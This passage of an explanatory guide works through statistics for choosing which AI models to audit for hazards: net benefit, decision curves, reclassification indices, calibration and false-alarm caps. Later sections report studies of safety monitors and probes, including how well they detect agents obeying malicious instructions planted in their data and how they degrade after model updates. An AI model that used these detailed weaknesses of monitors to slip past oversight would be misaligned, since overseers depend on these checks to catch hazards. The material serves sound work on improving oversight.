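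The threshold determines how much a false flag counts against a correct one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that this is because the expected benefit and expected harm of flagging a model are equal at the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and 100 models each have exactly that risk, the benefit of ten correct flags must equal the harm of 90 false ones.

The table applies the formula to the example with 1,000 models. It uses the two thresholds from the previous section, 10% for audits that always find the hazard and 16.7% for audits that find it 60% of the time.

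| Strategy | Correct flags | False flags | Net benefit per 1,000 models, *t* = 10% | Net benefit per 1,000 models, *t* = 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 30 | 120 | 30 − 120/9 = 16.7 | 30 − 120/5 = 6 |
| New rule | 36 | 160 | 36 − 160/9 = 18.2 | 36 − 160/5 = 4 |
| Audit every model | 50 | 950 | −55.6 | −140 |
| Audit no models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in correct flags. At a 10% threshold, the old rule has the same net benefit as a rule that flags 16.7 hazardous models and no sound ones. The highest possible net benefit is 50, for a rule that flags every hazardous model and no sound ones.

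### The break-even point

The new rule has a higher net benefit than the old one at the first threshold and a lower net benefit at the second, although its NRI is 0.078 at both. It adds 6.7 false flags for each extra detection, so it breaks even at a risk threshold of 13.0%. This is also the share of the 46 additional audits that produce a detection.

Similar calculations show when each rule is worth using. A rule beats auditing no models only if its yield (20% for the old rule, 18.4% for the new one) is above the threshold. Auditing every model beats the new rule if the threshold is below 1.7%, the share of hazardous models among the 804 that the new rule leaves unflagged. The new rule is therefore the best of the four strategies for thresholds between 1.7% and 13.0%, and the old rule is best between 13.0% and 20%.

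These limits apply to the two rules as they stand, with 150 and 196 flags, and not to the usefulness of the new signal. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, an organization with a 10% threshold could use the new score to choose 150 audits and get a net benefit of about 19.5, which is 2.8 more than the old rule and 1.3 more than the new one. The new signal improves the selection, but the new rule's 46 extra audits cancel part of that gain. Using the old score to choose 196 audits would give a net benefit of 15.6, less than under either rule, even though the NRI of that choice relative to the old rule is positive.

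### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, describe how to draw one. For audits, the steps are:

1. Choose a threshold and flag every model whose estimated risk is at or above it.
2. Count the correct and false flags, and calculate net benefit with the exchange rate for that threshold.
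3. Repeat this for the other thresholds in the range.
4. Do the same for each score, and add lines for auditing every model and auditing none.

The threshold determines both which models get a flag and how much each false flag counts. The next table gives points on the decision curves for the old and new scores, assuming bell curves and calibrated risks.

| Risk threshold | Old score | New score | Audit every model |
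|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 25.8 | 28.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 19.6 | −55.6 |
| 16.7% | 10.6 | 13.5 | −140 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 11.4 | −187.5 |

The reader finds the organization's threshold on the horizontal axis and picks the strategy with the highest line. In this example, the new score is the best choice at all five thresholds. At 16.7%, its net benefit is 2.9 higher than the old score's, although the new rule's was 2 lower than the old rule's. The new rule did worse because it flags 196 models, many of them with risks well below 16.7%. With its cutoff at 16.7%, the new score would flag only about 71.

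*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) warns about this kind of mismatch between costs and cutoffs. If a treatment costs almost nothing but doctors give it only to patients at high risk, a score that overstates everyone's risk will seem better than an accurate one because more people get treated. An evaluator who changes the exchange rate should therefore change the cutoff too, unless the flags are fixed.

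Some signals only give a yes or no, so they flag the same cases at every threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a blood marker for 100 men who might have aggressive prostate cancer. Performing a biopsy on all of them finds 25 cancers and leads to 75 unnecessary biopsies. Performing a biopsy only on the men the marker flags finds three fewer cancers but avoids 25 of the unnecessary biopsies. The two approaches have equal net benefit at a threshold of about 11%. A doctor who would do up to 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 5%, and should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone. A doctor who would do at most five has a threshold of 20% and should use the marker.

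The horizontal axis should cover only thresholds that someone might reasonably hold. In the prostate example, Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. He can imagine colleagues going as low as 6%, but thinks nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The graph therefore needs to cover 5% to 20%.

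An AI developer can find its range of thresholds in the same way. Suppose its staff agree only that finding a hazard averts a loss of 5 to 20 times the cost of an audit, and that audits find 60% to 100% of hazards. The thresholds then run from 5% to 33%. Staff should settle this range before they see the curves. Otherwise, they may choose the part of the graph where their preferred signal does best.

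Calibration also affects a decision curve. If the old score doubled every risk estimate, an organization with a 10% threshold would do 268 audits instead of 131, and its net benefit would fall from 16.8 to 12.3. With the same fault, the new score's net benefit would fall to 15.8, so the organization would do better with a calibrated old score, even though the new score would still have the higher AUROC.

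*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a real choice of this kind, between two scores for prostate cancer. The score with the higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. We can't tell from the AUROCs or the miscalibration which score leads to better decisions.

### Subtracting the cost of the signal

The calculations so far ignore the burden of obtaining the new signal. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests someone would do to find one true case if the test were perfect. If doctors would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive cancer, the burden of each scan equals 1/30 of the benefit of a correct flag. The evaluator then subtracts 1/30, or about 0.033, from the net benefit of any score that needs the scan, at every threshold.

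For AI audits, the deduction is the signal's cost per model divided by the value of a correct flag. Suppose a perfect audit costs $500,000 and finding a hazard prevents a $5 million loss. A correct flag is then worth $4.5 million, and the threshold is 10%. A signal that costs $9,500 per model, about the price of the PaperBench run in the previous section, reduces net benefit by the equivalent of 2.1 correct flags per 1,000 models.

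That is more than the 1.6 that the new rule adds, so the organization should not adopt the rule with this signal. The rule would break even at a signal price of $7,000 per model. If the organization used the new score with a 10% cutoff instead, it would gain 2.9 and could pay up to about $13,000 per model. The signal costs little compared with the audits, but its cost can still exceed the benefit it adds. With a probe that costs $50 per model, the deduction would be only 0.01.

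### How the NRI is related to net benefit

With two categories, the NRI is a special case of net benefit. Let *p* be the prevalence, Δ*d* the rise in the detection rate and Δ*f* the rise in the false-flag rate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes net benefit in terms of these rates. Subtracting the old rule's net benefit from the new rule's gives

gain in net benefit = *p* × Δ*d* − (1 − *p*) × Δ*f* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

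Now set the risk threshold equal to the prevalence. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) becomes *p*/(1 − *p*), which cancels the 1 − *p* in front of Δ*f*. What remains is *p* × (Δ*d* − Δ*f*). Since Δ*d* − Δ*f* is the two-category NRI,

NRI = (gain in net benefit at *t* = *p*) / *p*

In the example, the prevalence is 5%, so the exchange rate is 1/19. The old rule's net benefit is 30 − 120/19 = 23.7 per 1,000 models, and the new rule's is 36 − 160/19 = 27.6. The gain is 3.9 per 1,000, or 0.0039 per model. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.078, the NRI found earlier.

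This NRI therefore measures the gain for an organization that considers an audit worthwhile at a 5% risk. If the real threshold is 10%, it overstates the gain by a factor of 2.5.

*Net reclassification index at event rate* (Pencina, Steyerberg and D'Agostino, 2016) defends the version that also puts the cutoff at the prevalence, and shows that it compares the peaks of the two scores' relative utility curves. Relative utility is a score's improvement over the better of two simple strategies (auditing every model or auditing none), as a fraction of the improvement a perfect score would bring. It peaks at the prevalence because the two strategies are equally good there and a score has the most to add.

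However, the difference between the two peaks need not be the largest difference between the curves. For the bell-curve scores, the new score improves relative utility by 0.044 at a 5% threshold and by 0.057 at 10%. Pencina and colleagues consider it more informative to plot the whole curves.

### The weighted NRI

The weighted NRI described earlier uses a single weight, *w*. The version that Pencina and colleagues introduced in 2011 uses two amounts instead: *s*₁, the saving from flagging a hazardous model, and *s*₂, the saving from not flagging a sound one. It gives the average saving per model screened:

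weighted NRI = *s*₁ × (hazardous models moved up − moved down)/*N* + *s*₂ × (sound models moved down − moved up)/*N*

With the counts from the reclassification table, this is *s*₁ × (9 − 3)/1,000 + *s*₂ × (25 − 65)/1,000. If *s*₁ is $4.5 million and *s*₂ is $500,000, the new rule saves $7,000 per model, which equals the signal's break-even price.

Kerr and colleagues prove that the weighted NRI equals the gain in net benefit. Models that both rules flag add the same amount to each rule's net benefit, so they cancel out in the difference, and models that neither rule flags add nothing. That leaves only the models whose status changes, and each of these counts for the same benefit or cost in both measures. The formula above gives the gain in dollars. Dividing it by *s*₁ converts it to 0.0016 correct flags per model, as before.

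Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, extended the comparison to relative utility. Gains in net benefit, relative utility and the weighted NRI are rescaled versions of each other, so they always lead to the same conclusion at a given threshold, but the ordinary NRI can lead to a different one. In data on 1,938 women with suspected ovarian cancer, adding the tumor marker CA-125 to a risk score gave a negative ordinary NRI but positive values for the other three measures.

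That is the reverse of the invented example at a 16.7% threshold. Ovarian cancer was common among these women, at 28%, so the NRI weighted one detected cancer the same as only about 2.6 false alarms. A marker that causes four false alarms for every extra cancer it detects would have a negative NRI there, even if doctors would accept nine.

Some researchers have tried to correct the NRI by counting every person equally. Their "absolute NRI" divides the number of net correct moves by the number of people, which gives (6 − 40)/1,000, or −0.034, in the invented example. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, reject this measure because it makes sense only at a risk threshold of exactly 50%. They point out that in heart disease it would favor leaving nine people who will have a cardiovascular event untreated to spare ten others unnecessary treatment.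 A guideline threshold of 7.5% instead implies that one detection is worth 12.3 false alarms.

The calcium study described earlier shows how much the weights matter. Its NRI was 0.16 at a single cutoff of 10%, but Kerr and colleagues find that the calcium measurement introduced more errors than corrections. It moved a net 40 people with a coronary event and a net 156 people without one above the cutoff. If each person counts equally, the measurement looks harmful, at about −0.02. But at a 10% threshold, nine extra false alarms per extra detection are acceptable, and the measurement added only 3.9, so it raises net benefit by about 3.9 per 1,000 people. Kerr and colleagues don't recommend counting people equally, but use that count to show that a positive NRI can hide a net increase in errors.

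### Objections to net benefit

Evaluators don't need to agree on a single exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues, responding to the common objection that people can't agree on one, accept that the rate is subjective but say a reasonable range is enough. If one score has the higher net benefit curve over the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. They add that if doctors can't name any threshold, a predicted risk can't guide their decisions, so there is no reason to ask whether it is useful.

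This last argument doesn't fully apply to audits, because an organization with a fixed audit capacity can compare scores without specifying a threshold. Rapsomaniki and colleagues offer a similar method for medical budgets, in which the evaluator sets each score's cutoff so that every score uses up the same budget.

The objection is stronger when the curves cross within the range. One response is to average net benefit over the range by taking the area under the decision curve. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* criticizes this simple average for treating every threshold in the range as equally likely, and proposes weighting the thresholds by how common they are.

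Even a weighted average of net benefit can mislead if the value of a correct flag also varies. Suppose an organization thinks its audits are equally likely to find every hazard or only 60% of them, and that finding a hazard averts a loss of ten times the cost of an audit. Replacing the old rule with the new one changes net benefit, counted in correct flags, by +1.6 in the first case and −2 in the second, for an average of −0.2. But after subtracting the cost of the audit itself, a correct flag is worth nine audits in the first case and only five in the second. Measured in audits, the changes are +14 and −10, which average +2, so the new rule is slightly better even though its average change in net benefit is negative. *The continuous net benefit* gives a formula that avoids this error by weighting each threshold by the benefits and costs behind it as well as by how common it is.

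Another objection is that a single exchange rate treats all hazards as equally bad, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon counts as much as one that leaks customers' data. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* uses the same benefit and cost values for all outcomes and suggests thinking of these values as averages. For audits, using averages works if both rules catch a similar mix of hazards.

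A net benefit calculation that treats all hazardous models as equally harmful fails if they aren't. The new rule flags nine hazardous models that the old rule missed, but misses three that the old rule flagged. If each of those three is four times as harmful as each of the nine, the organization loses more than it gains, even before counting the 40 extra false flags. An evaluator can avoid this error by assigning a dollar value to each type of hazard and adding up the results. Since only 12 hazardous models change status, it would also be sensible to examine each one.

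Gains in net benefit often look too small to matter. The new rule gains 0.0016 per model, which looks unimpressive next to an NRI of 0.078. The gain is small partly because hazardous models are rare, so even a perfect score would reach a net benefit of only 0.05. Some researchers therefore divide net benefit by the prevalence, which gives the old rule 33% of the maximum and the new rule 36%. Others object that this hides the prevalence, which affects how much good a score can do.

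The size of the difference matters if running the signal costs money. Vickers and colleagues argue that the size is usually unimportant, since a wine merchant who can make only one of two deals will take the more profitable one, whether it earns $1,000 more or $100,000 more. Their argument is good only when the signal is free. To account for the cost, the evaluator can take the reciprocal of the gain, known as the test tradeoff. For the new rule, this is 1/0.00156, so the organization must run the signal on about 640 models to gain the equivalent of one extra correct flag with no extra false ones. At $9,500 per run, the organization would spend about $6.1 million for a benefit worth $4.5 million.

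### Reporting AUROC, calibration and net benefit together

The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues recommends net benefit alongside the AUROC and calibration, not as a replacement for them. The researchers reviewed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities can't score better on average than the correct ones, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or fully account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria. Only F1, which combines yield and detection rate, met neither.

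A low AUROC suggests that developers should look for better signals. Poor calibration shows that the stated risks need correcting, and may mean that the population differs from the one used to build the score. Net benefit measures whether using the score improves decisions on average. The researchers reject the argument that good discrimination and calibration are enough to justify using a score.

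They demonstrate the measures on ADNEX, a score that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumor, its AUROC was 0.91. There were 23% more malignant tumors than the score predicted. At the commonly recommended 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 414 women with malignant tumors and 164 with benign ones as high risk, for a net benefit of 0.44. Performing advanced surgery on all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.43. Despite its high AUROC, the score adds little at that threshold because nearly half of the women have cancer, so operating on everyone is already a good default.

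When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper measure improved, but most summary measures of classification, such as accuracy and F1, became notably worse. An evaluator who relied on those summary measures would have concluded that recalibration had made ADNEX worse.

They also call the NRI invalid because it is improper. In the decision-curve example, the version with doubled risks has an NRI of +0.06 compared with the correct old score at the same 10% cutoff, although it contains no new information and reduces net benefit by more than a quarter.

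## Setting the threshold for an audit

Doubling every risk estimate from the old score raised the number of audits from 131 to 268 without adding any information. To distinguish a better signal from a lower threshold, evaluators need to know how the organization sets its threshold and whether it will use the same method after the score changes.

### Three rules

An organization can audit every model whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it needs to estimate the cost of an audit, the loss averted by finding a hazard, and the chance that an audit finds a hazard that is present. The risk estimates also need to be calibrated. This rule doesn't limit the number of audits, so it may flag far more models than the auditors can handle.

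An organization can also cap the false-flag rate. Under this method, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach, it chooses the cutoff with the highest detection rate among those that flag at most, say, 5% of sound models. To set the cutoff, it needs only the scores of sound models that resemble those it will screen. A cap suits a developer that has promised its honest customers few delays, but the developer could keep that promise and still miss most hazardous models.

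Finally, it can audit the highest-scoring models up to its capacity. For this it needs a ranking and the number of audits it can do, but no costs, probabilities or models known to be sound. The weakness of this rule is that it uses the whole capacity even if almost every model is sound, and stops there even if many of the remaining models are dangerous.

The table applies the rules to 1,000 models at three levels of prevalence. It uses the old score's bell curves from the running example and assumes that the organization has corrected the risks for each prevalence.

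| Share of models hazardous | Risk above 10% | False-flag rate capped at 5% | Top 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 audits, 2 hazardous | 54 audits, 4 hazardous | 150 audits, 6 hazardous |
| 5% | 131 audits, 28 hazardous | 68 audits, 20 hazardous | 150 audits, 30 hazardous |
| 20% | 542 audits, 180 hazardous | 120 audits, 80 hazardous | 150 audits, 94 hazardous |

Changes in prevalence affect the risk threshold most, and at 20% prevalence it would require more than three times the available audits. They hardly affect the cap, because its cutoff depends only on sound models. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* gives a 2018 example of the same contrast. When positive cases are twice as common as negative ones, the cutoff that minimizes total errors wrongly flags 25.7% of the negative cases, while the cutoff with a 5% cap does not change.

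With the capacity rule, the last model on the list has a risk of about 1.6% when hazardous models are rare and over 40% when they are common. An organization can avoid auditing low-risk models by combining the capacity rule with a risk threshold. It then goes down the ranking until it runs out of audits or the risk falls below the threshold. If it runs out of audits while the risk is still high, it has a good reason to hire more auditors or hold back releases.

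The capacity rule is also harder to apply when models arrive throughout the year, because the organization can't rank them all at once. It has to choose a cutoff that would have flagged 15% of past models. Even if that rate holds, the number of flags varies from month to month. With 83 new models a month, the organization would get 12 or 13 flags a month on average, but once every two or three years it would get 19 or more in a single month.

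### Adjusting stated risks to a new prevalence

Researchers often build a score from a test set in which half of the models are hazardous. The risks it gives are then far too high for a population in which 5% are. The correction works on odds, the probability of being hazardous divided by the probability of being sound. If *r* is the stated risk, *p*₀ the prevalence in the test set and *p*₁ the prevalence among the models to be screened, then

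corrected odds = *r*/(1 − *r*) × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

and the corrected risk is the corrected odds divided by one plus the corrected odds. A stated risk of 50% has odds of 1. The odds of being hazardous are also 1 in the test set but 1/19 in the population, so the corrected odds are 1/19 and the corrected risk is 5%. A stated risk of 90% becomes 32%, and one of 99% becomes 84%.

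An organization that wants to audit models with a real risk above 10% should therefore set its cutoff at a stated risk of 68%. A cutoff of 10% on the uncorrected score would flag models with a real risk as low as 0.6%. Under the old score's bell curves, the organization would then run about 818 audits instead of 131.

The correction doesn't change the order of the models, so it doesn't affect the AUROC, the capacity rule or the cap. It assumes that hazardous and sound models each score the same way in the population as in the test set, which is doubtful if the planted hazards are cruder than real ones. It also assumes that the organization knows the real prevalence, which it may not. If the real prevalence is 1% rather than 5%, a stated risk of 50% should be corrected to 1% rather than 5%.

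### How many sound models it takes to certify a cap

The obvious way to apply a 5% cap, choosing the lowest cutoff that no more than 5% of a sample of sound models exceed, often lets the true false positive rate go above 5%. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016), this method kept the true rate under 5% in only about half of 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. Cross-validation did no better. Sampling error makes the cutoff slightly too high or too low about equally often.

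To be more confident, the organization needs a higher cutoff. The highest one that the sample can justify is the top score in the sample. Imagine the score that exactly 5% of all sound models exceed. A cutoff at the top sample score is too low only if every model in the sample is below that point. The chance of this is 95% for one model and 0.95^*n* for *n* independent ones. With *a* for the cap and *d* for the accepted chance of exceeding it, the sample must be large enough that (1 − *a*)^*n* ≤ *d*, or

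*n* ≥ log(*d*) / log(1 − *a*)

At 95% confidence, a score in the sample can serve as a certified cutoff only if the sample includes at least 29 sound models for a 10% cap, 59 for a 5% cap or 299 for a 1% cap.

It is better to use more than the minimum of 59 sound models, because a larger sample allows a lower cutoff. A cutoff at the highest of 59 sound scores usually flags far fewer than 5% of sound models. On the old score's bell curves, it would detect about 20% of hazardous models on average, while one that flags exactly 5% of sound models would detect about 40%. In a study by Gao with a 5% cap, the cutoff could be set at the second-highest score with 100 safe cases and at the twelfth-highest with 372.

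An organization might prefer to cap the share of hazardous models it misses. Tong and colleagues applied an equivalent cap to data on state-led mass killings, which began in only 60 of 6,365 cases. They suggest that to miss no more than 20% of the killings with 90% confidence, political scientists might have to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. The same sample-size formula applies, but it now gives the number of hazardous models needed. The running example has only 50, which is too few to certify a 5% miss rate even if the organization had identified all of them.

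### Thresholds that Gao fixed in advance

Gao tested how well certified cutoffs work for probes that monitor language models. The study covers individual requests and tasks rather than whole models, but its design resembles the comparison an organization would make before adopting a new signal. In each of four settings, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information with one that also uses a probe. Gao set cutoffs for both at 5% and 10% false alarm rates on separate data, then applied them to test cases.

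The monitors had to recognize high-stakes requests and predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in its data, and whether an agent would fail a task in business software.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% cap | Detection, 5% cap | False alarms, 10% cap | Detection, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Without probe | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
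| High-stakes requests | With probe | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Without probe | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| Refusals | With probe | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions | Without probe | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Planted instructions | With probe | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Business software | Without probe | 0.850 | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff |
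| Business software | With probe | 0.871 | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff | no cutoff |

For high-stakes requests, the probe raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection at the 5% false-alarm cap by 26 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would probably have dismissed the probe. At the 10% cap, its advantage in detection was under 8 points, and the interval includes zero. Even with the probe and an AUROC of 0.957, the detection rate at the 5% cap was only 64%, partly because Gao had 69 independent cases for setting the cutoff. The cutoff therefore had to be at the top score, and the monitor raised false alarms in 0.7% of the test cases when the cap allowed 5%.

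The monitors for planted instructions did much worse. At the 5% cap, the monitor with the probe caught one of 38 unsafe cases. At the 10% cap, it raised false alarms in 15 of 75 safe cases, twice the allowed rate, and a monitor that used only the probe did so in 14. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2% if the test cases came from the same population as the cases used to set the cutoff. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, since a certificate covers only cases like those in the sample. An organization that uses last year's models to set its cutoff faces the same risk when it screens a new model family.

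A monitor can also meet a cap on the overall false alarm rate while having a high rate in one group of tasks. At the 5% cap, the monitor without a probe raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the chat program Slack. They made up 14% of the safe Slack cases but under 3% of all safe cases.

In the business-software setting, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, fewer than the 29 needed to cap the false-alarm rate at 10%, and so set no cutoff. Without a cutoff, the monitors never raised an alarm, so a reported false-alarm rate of 0% would have been accurate but useless for judging them.

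The probe mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases, was another version from the planted-instructions test. Its AUROC was measured on single attempts by the agent and its detection rate on cases of up to ten attempts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The other monitors for planted instructions had AUROCs of about 0.8 on whole cases, and they also detected almost nothing at the 5% cap.

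Gao also trained a refusal probe specifically for false-alarm rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% cap its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt with a 5% cap lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Repeated checks

Organizations rarely check a model just once. They may run ten different tests, or the same test on ten checkpoints, and flag the model if any result is above the cutoff. If each check flags a sound model with probability *q* and the checks are independent, *n* of them flag it with probability

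1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound model, Gao puts the chance of at least one false alarm at 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. In the running example, ten such checks would send about 381 sound models to audit.

Checks that resemble each other usually flag fewer sound models between them than independent checks would. If ten checks each flag 5% of sound models, their combined rate can range from 5%, when they always agree, to 50%, when no two ever flag the same sound model. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read the same pieces of scientific code eight times and flagged a piece if any reading found a serious fault. One reading flagged 19.8% of the correct code and eight flagged 36.0%, whereas eight independent readings would have flagged 83%. Detection of faulty code rose less than false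 flags did, from 61.7% to 72.8%.

The remedy is to count each model once, by setting the cutoff on the sound models' highest scores across all their checks. This requires 59 sound models for a 5% cap, but it doesn't assume that a model's checks are independent. The cutoff will be higher, which reduces detection. In Gao's test of planted instructions, the monitor without a probe detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% cap with one attempt per case, and 2 of 38 with ten. These numbers are small, but the drop is consistent with a higher cutoff.

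### An old cutoff on a new score

Many organizations will keep their existing audit threshold when they add a signal. Suppose an organization audits any model that scores at least ten points across several tests, then adds a new test worth zero to three points. The new test can't lower any model's score, so the organization will do at least as many audits as before, even if the test is worthless.

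A score expressed as a probability has the same problem if its calibration changes. In the bell-curve example, the lowest-scoring of the 196 models audited with the new score have a real risk of about 6.6%. If the new score puts their risk at 10%, an unchanged cutoff of 10% would flag all 196. The organization would do 46 more audits without having decided to, and might credit the new signal with everything those extra audits found.

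Dong measured a change of this kind in a test on general-purpose code. The AI auditor read 110 defective Python functions and 150 correct ones eight times each, and the rule was always to flag a function after any finding it graded as serious. Adding a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of flagged functions from 57 to 122. The share of defective functions flagged rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, but the share of correct functions flagged also rose, from 16.0% to 36.7%.

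Updates to the models can also change the score. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in at most about 3%. The change in AUROC was again a poor guide to the change in detection. Across all updates, the median AUROC of a probe for high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014, but its median detection rate at 1% false positives fell by almost 12 percentage points. A probe for personal information had a larger drop in AUROC, 0.089, but a smaller drop in detection, less than 7 points.

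By the study's own criterion, Duan repaired every probe that needed it by mapping the updated model's internal activity back onto the original's. The repair needs no labeled examples, but someone has to notice the fault first. The study doesn't report how many cases would have passed an unchanged cutoff, and that number determines how many audits there are.

Before switching scores, the organization can apply both to the same models and count how many each one flags. It doesn't need to know which models are hazardous to do this. If the counts differ, it can choose a new cutoff or decide openly to do more audits.

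### Comparing scores at the same number of audits

When two scores select the same number of models, most disagreements between measures disappear. Suppose that an organization audits *K* of *N* models, that *H* of the *N* are hazardous, and that the score puts *x* of those on the audit list. Then

- the detection rate is *x*/*H*;
- the yield is *x*/*K*;
- the false-flag rate is (*K* − *x*)/(*N* − *H*);
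- the net benefit at risk threshold *t* is [*x* − (*K* − *x*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)]/*N*.

Only *x* differs between the two scores, and all four measures improve when it rises. If the new score identifies Δ*x* more hazardous models, the NRI is Δ*x*/*H* + Δ*x*/(*N* − *H*), which always has the same sign as Δ*x*. The two scores therefore rank in the same order on every measure, at any prevalence and any risk threshold.

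These measures can still make the same gain look very different in size. If 150 audits find 31 hazardous models with the new score and 30 with the old one, the detection rate rises by 2 percentage points, the yield by 0.7 points and the net benefit by 1.1 per 1,000 models (at a 10% threshold). The NRI is 0.021.

AUROC is the exception, because it also depends on the order of models far above or below the cutoff. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* sets out a 2026 protocol for testing this at review budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%. When models tie, it fills the last places at random so that every score uses exactly the same budget. Under the protocol, a reversal in AUROC doesn't prove a reversal at any of these budgets, and claims of practical benefit aren't allowed if the results at these budgets don't change.

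### More audits or a better signal

The same counts can separate the effect of the signal from that of doing more audits. Suppose that the organization in the running example finds the following numbers of hazardous models:

| | 150 audits | 196 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | 30 | 34 |
| New score | 31 | 36 |

The count of 31 is slightly below the 32 or 33 that the bell curves predicted. Moving from the old rule to the new one raises detections from 30 to 36. With the old score alone, 46 more audits would have found four of the six extra detections, so the signal accounts for the other two.

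This split counts the extra audits first. If the organization adopts the signal first, it gains one detection at 150 audits and then five from the extra audits. Both orders are valid, but they give different splits because the signal and the extra audits each add more detections when the other is in place. The useful figure for the signal is its gain at the number of audits the organization will actually do. That gain is two detections if it will do 196 audits anyway, and one if it will stay at 150.

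At a 10% risk threshold, doing 46 more audits with the old score lowers net benefit from 16.7 to 16.0 per 1,000 models, because fewer than 9% of those audits find a hazardous model. Adding the signal then raises it to 18.2. A report that gave only the total gain of 1.6 would hide the loss from doing more audits with the old score. With the new score, the 46 extra audits find five hazardous models, or 10.9%, which makes them just worth doing. They would not be worth doing if they found only four, so the organization shouldn't rely heavily on that conclusion.

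Economists and computer scientists have studied the same choice in social programs using a "prediction-access ratio", which divides the gain from more screening capacity by the gain from better predictions. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* introduced the ratio in 2023, and *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies it to screening for people in need. At 150 audits with the old score, the ratio is 4/1, so the organization should be willing to pay up to four times as much for the 46 extra audits as for the signal.

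At $500,000 each, the audits cost $23 million, or $5.75 million per extra detection. A test that costs $9,500 per model would cost $9.5 million for its one extra detection, so the audits are better value. A probe that costs $50 per model would cost only $50,000 for the same detection, which extra audits could not plausibly match. If the organization will do 196 audits anyway, the $9,500 test finds two more hazardous models, at $4.75 million each.

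*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* uses a model in which expanding a small capacity is almost always more cost-effective than improving prediction, unless the expansion costs several orders of magnitude more. Audit selection may well be an exception, for two reasons. Capacity is small in that model when it is below the share of people who need help, but the 150 audits in our example are three times the number of hazardous models. Also, 46 audits cost hundreds of times as much as a cheap probe.

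### A comparison that reverses with the severity rule

Dong also compared two AI auditors on the 260 Python functions, without matching the number of flags. Each auditor read every function eight times and graded each finding as serious or advisory. Only a serious finding counted as a flag under the planned rule, but an exploratory analysis counted any finding.

| What counts as a flag | Auditor | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
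|---|---|---|---|
| A serious finding | GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 of 110 (30.0%) | 24 of 150 (16.0%) |
| A serious finding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 110 (3.6%) | 5 of 150 (3.3%) |
| Any finding | GPT-5.6 Terra | 38 of 110 (34.5%) | 29 of 150 (19.3%) |
| Any finding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 of 110 (59.1%) | 51 of 150 (34.0%) |

GPT-5.6 Terra caught about eight times as many defects as Claude Sonnet 4.6 when only serious findings counted, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught far more when all findings did. The NRI for replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also changed sign, from −0.14 under the first rule to +0.10 under the second. Both analyses used the same findings from the auditors and differed only in which ones counted.

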